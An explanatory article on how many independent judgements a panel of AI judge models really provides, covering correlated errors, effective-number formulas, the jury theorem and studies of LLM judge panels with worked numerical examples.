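# Measuring how many independent judgements a set of AI models provides

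## Why nine models may not give nine opinions

A panel is a set of AI models, called members, whose judgements of the same items are combined into a single verdict. An item can be a question, a claim or a comparison between two texts. Researchers now commonly use panels to grade language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs write thousands of long answers, and expert human markers are slow and expensive, so researchers use other language models as markers. Any one model has quirks as a marker, such as a preference for its own writing. A panel should be more reliable than a single model, provided its members do not all make the same mistakes.

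*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test of how well AI systems read Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, uses a panel of this kind. Experts split the right answer to each of 120 questions about professional documents into small claims, 5,414 in total. GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judge the responses. Each judge receives the question, one claim and the response, and votes yes or no on whether the response states the claim. The response earns the point if at least two of the three judges vote yes.

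*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) instead has three models grade essays on German public law and keeps the median grade. Human marks are an unreliable standard in this field. When many markers regraded the same law-exam answers, the lowest and highest marks for each answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. *GPBam* also cites a comparison of 27 models on German exam scripts, in which pooling several models tracked the examiners' marks more closely than any single model did. Pooling can therefore help, and an old mathematical result explains when.

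### Independent voters

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem, which concerns groups that choose between two options by majority vote. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

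If three voters are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, where the factor of 3 is needed because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such voters this rises to 83.7%, and with nine to 90.1%. If each voter were right less than half the time, a larger group would do worse.

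Majority voting is more accurate than a single model only because, on some items, a minority of the models errs and the others outvote it. If a model is right 70% of the time, the majority of three copies that always give the same answer is also right 70% of the time, because no copy is ever outvoted.

### What correlation does to an average

Many panels average scores instead of counting votes. For these panels, a useful measure is the variance of the error, which is its mean squared distance from its own average. Suppose each member's score differs from the true value by an error with variance σ². If the errors of k members are uncorrelated, the error of their average has variance σ²/k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

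Now let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1; at 0 the errors have no linear relation, at 1 they move in lockstep.) The variance of a sum is the sum of all the individual variances and all the covariances between pairs. That gives k terms of size σ² and k(k − 1) terms of size ρσ². Dividing by k², because an average is a sum divided by k, leaves

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

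With σ² set to 1 and ρ to 0.4, the two cases soon part company:

| Members | Variance, independent errors | Variance, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The right-hand column does not fall below 0.4, however many members join. One can treat each error as the sum of a part common to all members, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to each member, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging tends to cancel the specific parts, but the common part remains because it is the same in every score.

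Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the formula to hiring panels, peer review and juries of language models, and separates a judge's lasting bias from the noise that changes at every judgement. For twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9, averaging cuts the noise to 0.29 of one member's. The variance of the bias hardly moves: the formula leaves 91% of it in place. Such a panel gives much steadier scores than one judge and scarcely more accurate ones. (A bias of the same size in every member on every item is worse still. It shifts the mean, so it never enters the variance at all.)

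When Shaik and colleagues ran their three judges repeatedly on the same responses, the overall scores varied by less than 0.2 percentage points. They took this, together with figures on how often the judges agree, as support for treating the majority verdict as a stable measurement. The verdict is stable, but that doesn't make it accurate, because the scores would vary just as little if all three judges repeated the same misreading on every run.

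### Measuring dependence between two models

Finding shared mistakes directly requires an answer key, which gives the correct answer for each item in a set. Each model then gets an error indicator for each item, which is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. Here are invented figures for two models, A and B, on 100 items.

| | B wrong | B right |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 18 | 12 |
| A right | 12 | 58 |

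Each model is wrong on 30 items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of items, but both are wrong on 18%. The Pearson correlation expresses this excess on a scale from −1 to 1. For yes/no variables, it is the share of items that both models get wrong minus the share expected under independence, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Here, that is (0.18 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.43. The Pearson correlation between yes/no variables is called phi, and when those variables record errors, it is also called the error correlation.

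Phi can reach 1 only when two models have equal error rates, which matters when a set includes both strong and weak models. If one model errs on 10% of items and another on 30%, phi is only 0.51 even when the weaker model errs on every item the stronger one gets wrong.

Information theory offers a second way to describe dependence. *Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011) reviews its main quantities. The starting point is entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is. It is the sum of −p log p over the variable's possible values, where p is the probability of each value. The unit is the bit for logarithms to base 2 and the nat for natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Model A's error indicator, whose two values have probabilities of 30% and 70%, has an entropy of 0.881 bits, and so does B's.

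Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. It equals the sum of the two entropies minus the joint entropy, which is the entropy of the pair taken as one variable with four possible values. For A and B this gives 0.881 + 0.881 − 1.635 = 0.127 bits, so learning whether B erred on an item removes about a seventh of the uncertainty about whether A did. The result would be 0 if their errors were independent and 0.881 if they were identical. For two yes/no variables, correlation is zero exactly when mutual information is zero. When a variable has more values, such as which of four options a model picked, correlation can be zero even if the variables are dependent, because it measures only linear relations.

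Total correlation extends mutual information to a whole panel. It is the sum of the members' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero only if all the members are independent. For two models it equals the mutual information, which is 0.127 bits in the example. Adding a third model that perfectly copies B raises the total correlation by B's entropy, to 1.01 bits. Total correlation can also detect dependence that pairwise comparisons miss. If A and B each err on half of all items, independently of each other, and a third model errs exactly when only one of them does, then every pair is independent. But any two members' errors determine the third's, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

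All of this applies to outputs as well as errors, but the results differ. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and two models each judge a claim correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. Both say yes to 49% of the true claims and 9% of the false ones, which is 29% of all claims, compared with 25% if their outputs were unrelated. Their outputs correlate at 0.16 and have about 0.02 bits of mutual information because both models tend to answer correctly. Among the true claims alone, the joint yes rate of 49% equals 0.7 × 0.7. The outputs are conditionally independent, which means that once a stated fact is known, in this case the true answer, one model's output doesn't help predict the other's.

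Votes are often not independent even when the true answer is held fixed, because other circumstances, such as an ambiguous wording or a popular misconception, also push them the same way. Holding more of these circumstances fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it more certain that voters do worse than a coin flip in some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

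For example, suppose each voter is right 80% of the time on three quarters of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, which are trick questions. Each voter is then right 70% of the time overall, and voters err independently within each kind of item. A majority of three is right 76.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% if errors were independent across all items. A majority of nine is right 80.2% of the time, compared with 90.1%. A very large panel would fall back to 75%, because its majority would get all the ordinary items right and all the trick questions wrong. The correlation between any two voters' errors in this example is only 0.14.

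### Why models might err together

Members of a panel usually vote without seeing one another's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this does not make the votes independent. Two votes that never influence each other can still have a common cause. Human voters share many such causes, such as witness reports, concepts and methods, and even the heat in the room.

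Language models may make similar errors because they share training data, since every large developer draws on much the same public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast 568 yes/no questions whose outcomes were already settled. It lists shared training data first among its explanations. Some of the correlation is automatic, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Even forecasters with nothing in common would show some correlation. Similar training methods may also contribute, since developers commonly adjust their models by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, which may give different models similar habits. Nearly all of the models also use the same basic design, the transformer.

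Some models also descend from others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. The figure was 97% for two of Meta's Llama models, one of which apparently extends the other to handle images. It was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer can also train a new model on an existing model's answers, including any mistakes in them, a practice known as distillation.

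In a larger set of 349 models, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This overlap was greater between models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. It was also greater between more accurate models, even after allowing for those factors. Phi instead depends on how often both models are wrong. Only phi is useful with yes/no items, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

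Finally, models may fail together because of the question itself. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that gpt-4.1 and three versions of Claude all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. Common misconceptions could explain this, and so could flawed questions. If the answer key is mistaken, the models may be right.

### How many judgements, and who can tell?

A panel of models can supply far fewer independent judgements than it has members, which matters to anyone who relies on it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated that nine models from seven families supplied about two. Such a figure is called an effective number, meaning the number of independent members that would match the panel in some stated respect.

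Kohli had an answer key built from 100 human judgements per item. Most people who use a panel have no answer key, and would have little need for the panel if they did. They would like a label-free method, which finds the effective number from the outputs alone. The obstacle is common-mode error, which all members make together, so no disagreement reveals it. In the Microsoft test, three yes votes look the same whether the response states the claim or all three judges have misread it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) both prove that votes and scores cannot distinguish these two cases without further assumptions or outside evidence.

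## What an effective number can mean

An effective number is the size of an imaginary panel of independent members that matches a real panel on some property, such as the variance of its average or how often its majority is right. A claim like "nine models are worth two" has no definite meaning until someone chooses which property to match and what to hold fixed, including how accurate the imaginary members are and which items they judge.

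The choice of property makes no difference in one important case. Suppose each member estimates a quantity, such as a temperature, and the errors follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, equal variances and equal correlations. The error of the average is then also normal, so its variance determines all its other properties, including how often the average falls within a degree of the truth, how confident anyone should be in it, and how much information it carries. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, paid special attention to normal errors and found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

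Yes/no votes are less obliging.

### Four counts for nine voters

Suppose nine members answer yes/no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. On 10% of the questions, something makes all nine members wrong. On the other 90%, they err independently, each with probability 2/9. Each member is therefore wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 30% of the questions. The imaginary members also err independently, each with probability 30%, whichever answer is correct.

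The variance-based count is the number of independent members whose average error would have the same variance as the panel's. Two members are both wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)² = 14.4% of items, compared with 9% under independence, so the correlation ρ between their errors is (0.144 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.259. For k members, each with error variance σ², setting the variance of the panel's average error equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For this panel of nine, the count is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.259) = 2.9.

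The accuracy-based count is the number of independent members, each as accurate as a real panel member, whose majority would be right as often as the panel's. When the common failure does not occur, at least five of the nine members are right with probability 0.970, so the panel's majority is right on 0.9 × 0.970 = 87.3% of items. The majority of seven independent members would be right on 87.4%, so this count is about 7.

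The evidence-based count is the number of independent agreeing votes that would justify as much confidence as the panel's agreement does. All nine members agree on the right answer on 0.9 × (7/9)⁹ = 9.4% of items and on the wrong answer on 10.0%. A unanimous verdict is right only 48% of the time, although a single member is right 70% of the time. Each independent agreeing vote would multiply the odds of being right by 0.7/0.3. The odds that a unanimous verdict is right are 0.94 to 1, slightly worse than even, so the count is just below zero.

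An information-based count is the number of independent members whose votes would give as much information about the true answer as the panel's votes do, measured as the mutual information between votes and answer. When yes and no are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, and the panel's nine votes remove 0.69 bits of it. Nine independent members would remove 0.64 bits, ten would remove 0.68 and eleven would remove 0.71, so the count is between 10 and 11, which is more than the number of members on the panel.

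That odd result comes from the dissenters. If at least one member disagrees, the common failure cannot have happened, and each member is right 78% of the time instead of 70%. An eight-to-one verdict is right 99.98% of the time, and the majority is right on 96.6% of all items with any dissent. Someone who knew how this panel fails could do slightly better by reversing its unanimous verdicts, but would still be right only 87.9% of the time. The additional information is mostly useful for telling which verdicts deserve trust. Someone who didn't know how the panel fails would not benefit from it, and would probably trust the unanimous verdicts most.

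*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses this mutual information to choose language models for a panel. It shows that, if errors do not depend on the true answer, the information a new member adds equals the information its vote gives alone, minus the mutual information between that vote and the existing votes, plus the mutual information between the new member's error and the existing errors. Correlated errors therefore increase the amount added, but they also make the votes more redundant, which increases the amount subtracted. In the nine-voter example, the redundancy has the larger effect at first, so the second member adds 0.06 bits, compared with 0.10 if errors were independent. By the ninth member, the panel as a whole gives more information than it would with independent errors.

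### The same correlation in a different panel

A second panel has the same 30% error rate for each member and the same correlation of 0.259, but its errors overlap differently. All nine members are right together on 37.7% of items, and on the rest each errs independently 48.1% of the time. Comparing individual error rates or pairs of members cannot distinguish this common-success panel from the common-failure panel above.

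| | Common-failure panel | Common-success panel |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-based count | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Majority right | 87.3% | 71.7% |
| Accuracy-based count | about 7 | between 1 and 3 |
| Unanimous verdict right | 48% | 99.8% |
| Evidence-based count | about 0 | about 7 |
| Information about the true answer | 0.69 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Information-based count | 10 to 11 | about 4 |

The variance-based count depends on how widely the share of wrong votes spreads around 30%, while a majority verdict depends only on whether that share exceeds one half. In the common-failure panel, much of the spread comes from a few items that all nine members get wrong, but the majority verdict on those items would be just as wrong with only five wrong votes. The common-success panel has many close votes, and the majority is wrong in almost half of them.

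Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive the variance-based count as above, then use it to estimate majority accuracy by treating the number of correct votes as roughly normally distributed. Their approximation gives 77% for both panels, which is ten points too low for one and more than five too high for the other. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, explains the underlying problem for three voters. Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three are right together, so they don't determine the majority's accuracy. Zhang therefore assumes that the members' shared chance of being right varies from item to item following a beta distribution. Any formula that calculates a majority's accuracy from a correlation needs an assumption of this sort.

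In practice, the counts can be closer than this. The nine judges that Kohli tested judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, they had a variance-based count of 2.18 and were individually right 67.5% of the time on average. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time. The majority of three independent judges with 67.5% accuracy would have been right at least 75% of the time, so the accuracy-based count is below 3. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Two independent judges with 67.5% accuracy would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed, if the three labels were equally common and wrong votes split evenly between the two wrong labels. Those conditions hold only roughly, but a count of about two fits all three definitions here.

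The counts also have to converge when members are nearly copies of each other. Zhang compared buy and sell calls on US stocks by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.96. The variance-based count was 1.03. The majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, almost the same as the models' 60.1% average. A majority vote of three independent models with that average accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

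None of these counts shows whether a panel beats its best member, because each compares the panel with hypothetical members of average accuracy. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, reports a variance-based count of about 2.6 for 21 judge configurations, and the panel outperformed each of them. The count was similar on Kohli's second dataset, at 2.35, but there the panel was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%.

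### When more agreement means less

The evidence-based count can fall as a panel grows. If three members of the common-failure panel vote and all agree, they are right 79% of the time. The figure is 72% for five members and 48% for nine. Nine independent members would very rarely all agree, so unanimity suggests that the common failure has occurred.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the effect with an imaginary Roman pot that is equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element the test detects, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence in a British origin peaks at 95% after five straight positives. After twenty it falls to 62%, less than one ordinary test would justify, and with further positives it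 approaches 50%. By the evidence-based count, five agreeing tests are worth 3.6 independent ones and twenty are worth 0.6.

The failure can be much rarer than that. Gunn and colleagues modelled police line-ups using witness error rates from experiments, and assumed that one line-up in 10,000 is biased towards the suspect. Under those assumptions, ten witnesses all identifying the suspect was weaker evidence of guilt than three doing so. They also cite a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him.

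To calculate any of these figures, you need to know how often the common failure happens and how it affects the votes, so you can't work out the evidence-based count from the agreement alone.

### Independent given what?

Defining independence also requires a choice. A language model normally produces an answer by drawing at random from a probability distribution determined by its prompt and internal settings, and each call makes a separate draw. So if someone puts the same question to two models a thousand times, the first model's answer on a given run does not help to predict the second's. This is true even for two copies of one model, as long as neither sees the other's answer.

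Bertalanič and Fortuna write that independent sampling has zero correlation "by construction", so that N samples count as N independent judgements. They also measured how strongly the correctness of thirty copies of one model was correlated across items, before the copies had exchanged any answers. The correlation was 0.96 on hard multiple-choice exam questions and 0.92 on graduate-level science questions. By the variance-based formula, the thirty samples then count as little more than one. The sampling is the same in both cases, but the zero correlation applies to a fixed item, while the measured correlations are taken across items.

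Across a set of items, the covariance of two members' errors equals their average covariance within an item plus the covariance of their error probabilities across items. When members are called separately, the within-item part is zero, so all the dependence comes from the same items being hard for different members. Suppose every member errs 10% of the time on half the items and 90% of the time on the other half. Their errors correlate at 0.64 over the whole set, and the effective number for nine members is 1.5. On either half alone, the correlation is zero and the effective number is nine. An effective number therefore depends on the set of items as well as the panel.

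Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four kinds of independence by what one holds fixed: nothing, the true answer, all the common causes of the opinions, or those causes together with the true answer. The choice matters a good deal for the earlier voters, who were right on 80% of ordinary items but only 40% of the trick questions that made up a quarter of the set. If half of each kind have the answer yes, nine such voters have the following variance-based counts:

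| Held fixed | Correlation | Count for nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| True answer | 0.14 | 4.2 |
| True answer and kind of item | 0 | 9 |

The correlation with nothing held fixed is between the votes themselves. It is the only one of the three that needs no answer key, but it counts agreement that comes from models being right as redundancy. Holding the true answer fixed removes that agreement and leaves the models' tendency to err together. Holding the kind of item fixed as well removes the effect of shared difficulty, and here no correlation remains.

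The count of nine is misleading for someone who wants to know how often the majority will be right on this mix of items, because the trick questions lower the majority's accuracy whether or not their effect is attributed to difficulty. Holding difficulty fixed helps to find out whether models share flaws beyond finding the same items hard. Kohli used both approaches. The count of 2.18 takes only the answer key into account. A simulation of independent judges, which predicted about 94% accuracy for the majority, also sorted the items by how much human annotators disagreed.

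Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that an analysis of jury votes should hold the jurors' shared evidence fixed, because the defendant's guilt affects their votes only through that evidence. A panel of models reading the same document is in much the same position.

Holding more facts fixed can also create dependence. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe two agents who each watch a different suspect, where the suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon. If the suspects decide independently, the agents' opinions are independent too. But once it is certain that the suspects did not meet, an agent who saw one leave can infer that the other stayed at home, and can therefore infer what the other agent believes. If each suspect leaves half the time, the agents' opinions have a correlation of −0.5 given no meeting. Models that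 each read a different part of a file could show the same pattern.

### Similar outputs, shared votes and shared errors

Two models can be similar and still be independent, just as two fair coins have the same distribution of outcomes but land independently. Two models that each say yes to half of a set of claims might say yes to the same half, to opposite halves or to unrelated ones, so their equal yes rates don't show whether their answers are related. Even models with identical probabilities on every item can make uncorrelated errors. If each is right with probability 0.7 on every item, their errors on separate calls have zero correlation.

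Correlation between votes differs from correlation between errors. Five perfect models always agree, so on a set containing both answers their votes correlate at 1, and their effective number based on votes alone is one. Their error correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero) because they make no errors. Five models that always repeat one another's mistakes would also have a vote-based count of one, so a low count can occur with either an excellent panel or a useless one.

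A high effective number based on outputs can be just as uninformative. In one of Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, thirty copies of a small model solved arithmetic word problems and then revised their own answers. The effective number was 6.1 when calculated from the variety of their final answers. Their correctness correlated at 0.69 across problems, which gives an effective number of 1.4 under the variance-based formula. The copies often failed on the same problems but gave different wrong answers.

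## Counting from the correlation of errors

The usual way to estimate an effective number starts from errors, so it needs an answer key. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Mark each member's answer to each item, writing 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
2. For every pair of members, compute phi, the correlation between their two columns of marks. A panel of k members has k(k − 1)/2 pairs.
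3. Average the phis.
4. Divide k by 1 + (k − 1) × mean phi. The result is the variance-based count.
5. Draw the same number of items at random from the set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and recompute the count. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Statisticians call this procedure the bootstrap.

Kohli's nine judges form 36 pairs. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, phi ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 across the pairs, with a mean of 0.391. The count is therefore 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, and 10,000 bootstrap draws gave an interval from 2.07 to 2.31. Each draw keeps an item's nine marks together, because drawing separately for each judge would destroy the correlations. In Kohli's tests on smaller samples, the estimate became stable at 200 to 300 items.

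### Where the formula comes from

The earlier derivation gave every pair of errors the same correlation, but it also works when the correlations differ. If all k errors have variance σ², their covariances add up to k(k − 1)σ² times the mean correlation ρ̄, so

variance of the average = (σ²/k)[1 + (k − 1)ρ̄].

Setting this equal to σ²/n gives n = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ̄].

The formula's derivation requires equal variances, not equal correlations. Kohli nevertheless describes roughly equal correlations as an assumption of the formula, and checked it with a count based on the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which came to 2.16. When variances differ, the formula describes an average of errors that have first been rescaled to the same variance, as Li, Yu and Li (2026) point out in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* The rescaling makes little difference for Kohli's judges. A judge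 that errs at rate p has error variance p(1 − p), so their error rates of 28.2% to 35.6% give variances between 0.20 and 0.23.

The formula measures what a panel provides when every member has equal weight. When correlations are unequal, this can be less than the members could provide. Suppose a panel has eight identical copies of one model and a ninth model whose errors are independent of theirs. Of the 36 pairs, 28 have a correlation of 1 and eight have a correlation of 0, so the mean is 0.78 and the count is 1.25. That count is correct for an equal-weight average, in which the copies together outweigh the ninth model eight to one. Keeping only one of the copies would leave a panel of two with a count of 2.

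The denominator comes from survey research. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" for the factor by which a complicated sampling plan increases the variance of an estimate. Interviewing ten people in one village is cheaper than interviewing one in each of ten villages, but neighbours tend to resemble one another, so the tenth interview in the same village adds less information. With b interviews per village and a correlation of ρ between neighbours' answers, the design effect is 1 + (b − 1)ρ. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, 1975) derives this from the variance of a sum, as above.

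In a panel, each item corresponds to a village and the members' marks on it to the interviews. Kohli's 9,000 marks therefore estimate the judges' overall error rate about as precisely as 2,180 independent marks would. According to a handbook from the UN Statistics Division, a survey has a different design effect for each quantity it estimates. A panel likewise has a different count for each task. Lynn and Gabler note that Kish's expression holds when every cluster has the same number of observations, which for a panel means that every member must answer every item.

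Clemen and Winkler reached the same formula by a different argument in 1985, which Broomell and Budescu summarise in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* After a decision maker consults several equally correlated experts, some error variance remains. The equivalent number of independent experts is the number that would leave the same variance. Clemen and Winkler called the resulting limits on precision "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) likewise say that another correlated expert usually adds very little information.

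Broomell and Budescu also show that the expression appears in a 1978 formula by Robin Hogarth for the correlation between a group's average estimate and the truth. The square of that correlation, divided by the square of a typical individual's, equals k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ̄]. Hogarth's ρ̄ is the correlation between the experts' estimates, whereas Clemen and Winkler's is the correlation between their errors. In one study that Broomell and Budescu cite, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60. Hogarth's version gives a count of 1.6, so averaging all thirteen forecasts would raise the correlation with the truth by a factor of √1.6, or about 1.26. Accurate forecasts also correlate with each other, so this count doesn't mean that the forecasters' errors were equivalent to only 1.6 independent errors.

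### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's judges were two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They answered questions from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people had labelled every item, and Kohli treated the most common human label as the correct answer. Two of its three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, use the task described earlier, in which a judge decides how one sentence relates to another. In the third, AlphaNLI, a judge reads two observations and picks the likelier of two explanations for what happened between them. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among items on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot. The judges also answered 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses to a request.

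Kohli also simulated how the panel would perform if its members erred independently. The simulation used a table for each judge showing how often that judge gave each label when each label was correct, with separate figures for the three levels of human disagreement. For each item, it drew every judge's vote independently from that judge's table and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times.

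| Dataset | Count, with 95% interval | Mean phi | Majority right | Simulated majority right | Best judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 [2.07, 2.31] | 0.391 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 [2.21, 2.51] | 0.354 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 [2.32, 2.69] | 0.328 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 [1.83, 2.20] | 0.440 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the main dataset, the real panel's accuracy fell 22.0 percentage points short of the simulated panel's, with an interval from 19.5 to 24.1. On RewardBench, the gap was only 6.8 points, even though the count was lower. The gap depends on how often the judges err as well as on how much their errors overlap, so a lower count does not necessarily mean a larger gap.

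All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of these they all gave the same wrong label, so 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. In about half of the 51 failures, the judges mostly saw a contradiction where people had chosen one of the other labels.

Kohli then tested whether the result held when the judges answered under different conditions. Rewording the prompt gave a count of 2.17, and reversing the order of its labels gave 2.15. The judges normally ran at a temperature of 0, which makes a model always pick its most probable next word. Raising it to 0.5 to add randomness gave 2.17. Only step-by-step reasoning before answering had a clear effect, lowering the count to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning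 amplifies shared errors, which is plausible, but the votes alone can't confirm it.

To test how much of the overlap came from disputed items, Kohli shuffled each judge's marks among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This kept each judge's error rate the same at each level but removed any other link between the judges' errors. Mean phi fell to 0.060, and none of 10,000 shuffles reached 0.391. Human disagreement therefore explains little of the correlation, although items that people find clear could still be hard for models.

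### Would better weights help?

Three alternatives to equal voting did little for this panel. The Dawid–Skene method estimates the judges' error patterns and the correct answers together, without an answer key. It was right on 70.7% of MNLI items, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote, but on AlphaNLI it closed 10.5% of the gap to the simulated panel. Weighting each judge by its accuracy gave 72.2% on MNLI. Choosing weights from the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from the panel.

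The results don't support such a strong conclusion. Giving all the weight to one judge is also a weighting scheme, and Kohli's figures show that the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Finding that judge requires an answer key, but so does weighting by accuracy. Accuracy weights also had almost no chance to help on MNLI. The judges were right between 64.4% and 71.8% of the time, so the four best judges together would still carry less weight than the five worst. The weights could therefore settle the 11 ties but couldn't overturn a five-to-four majority.

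Removing judges also gave mixed results. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points but slightly lowered the count. Leaving out Llama 4 Scout lowered the count by 0.13, more than removing any other judge, but changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Someone who used the count to decide which judges to keep would have kept both.

### The comparison with people

Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would have counts of 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the three ChaosNLI datasets, about twice the figures for the models. Only a small part of the difference comes from comparing ten people with nine models, since nine people with the same correlations would have counts of about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9.

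For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 that people had given, so the estimate doesn't follow particular people from item to item. This treats annotators as interchangeable, which is reasonable for estimating the average correlation between strangers from the same pool. Ten colleagues who had trained together might share more errors.

The answer key creates a larger problem, because it comes from the same people. If most annotators misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading counts as the correct answer, so the annotators can never all be wrong on an item, though the models can. On AlphaNLI, where there are only two options, no more than half of the annotators can be wrong on any item, which keeps the correlation between human errors below 0.5 however often people really fail together. The comparison would therefore make models appear to share more errors than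 people even if both groups had the same tendency to fail together, though models may well share more.

### A shortcut through the variance

The count can be calculated without a separate phi for every pair. If k members err independently at the same rate p, the number of members that are wrong on an item has the binomial variance kp(1 − p). A pairwise correlation of ρ multiplies this variance by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ. One can therefore estimate the design effect by counting the wrong answers on each item and dividing the variance of those totals by the binomial variance. Dividing k by the design effect gives the count. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the underlying formula for yes/no variables that share the same rate and the same pairwise correlation.

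The shortcut works only if the members have similar error rates. Suppose five members err independently, at rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The variance of their tallies is 0.95, but the binomial formula gives 1.05 for their average rate. The shortcut would therefore give a count of 5.5 for these five members.

Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, applied the shortcut to five small models run locally. The models judged which Fedora Linux packages involve cryptography, so that an organisation could find software to update before quantum computers can break its cryptography. All five models gave usable answers for 63,529 packages. On average, a model voted yes on 8.2% of these packages, which gives a binomial variance of 0.378. The observed variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large, so the five models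 provided the equivalent of 1.6 independent judgements.

Hirsch and colleagues, however, tallied yes votes rather than errors, so five perfect models would count as one, as in the earlier example. That is reasonable in Hogarth's sense, since five perfect experts are no better than one. But the count doesn't measure shared bias, though Hirsch and colleagues partly interpret their result that way.

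Their figure of 1.6 could in fact arise with no shared flaws at all. Suppose 8% of packages are relevant, and each model votes yes on 75% of the relevant packages and 2.4% of the others, independently once the true answer is known. The shortcut applied to votes gives 1.6, nearly the same as the published figure. Applied to the errors of the same models, the standard estimator gives 3.6. (It is less than five because the relevant packages are harder for every model.)

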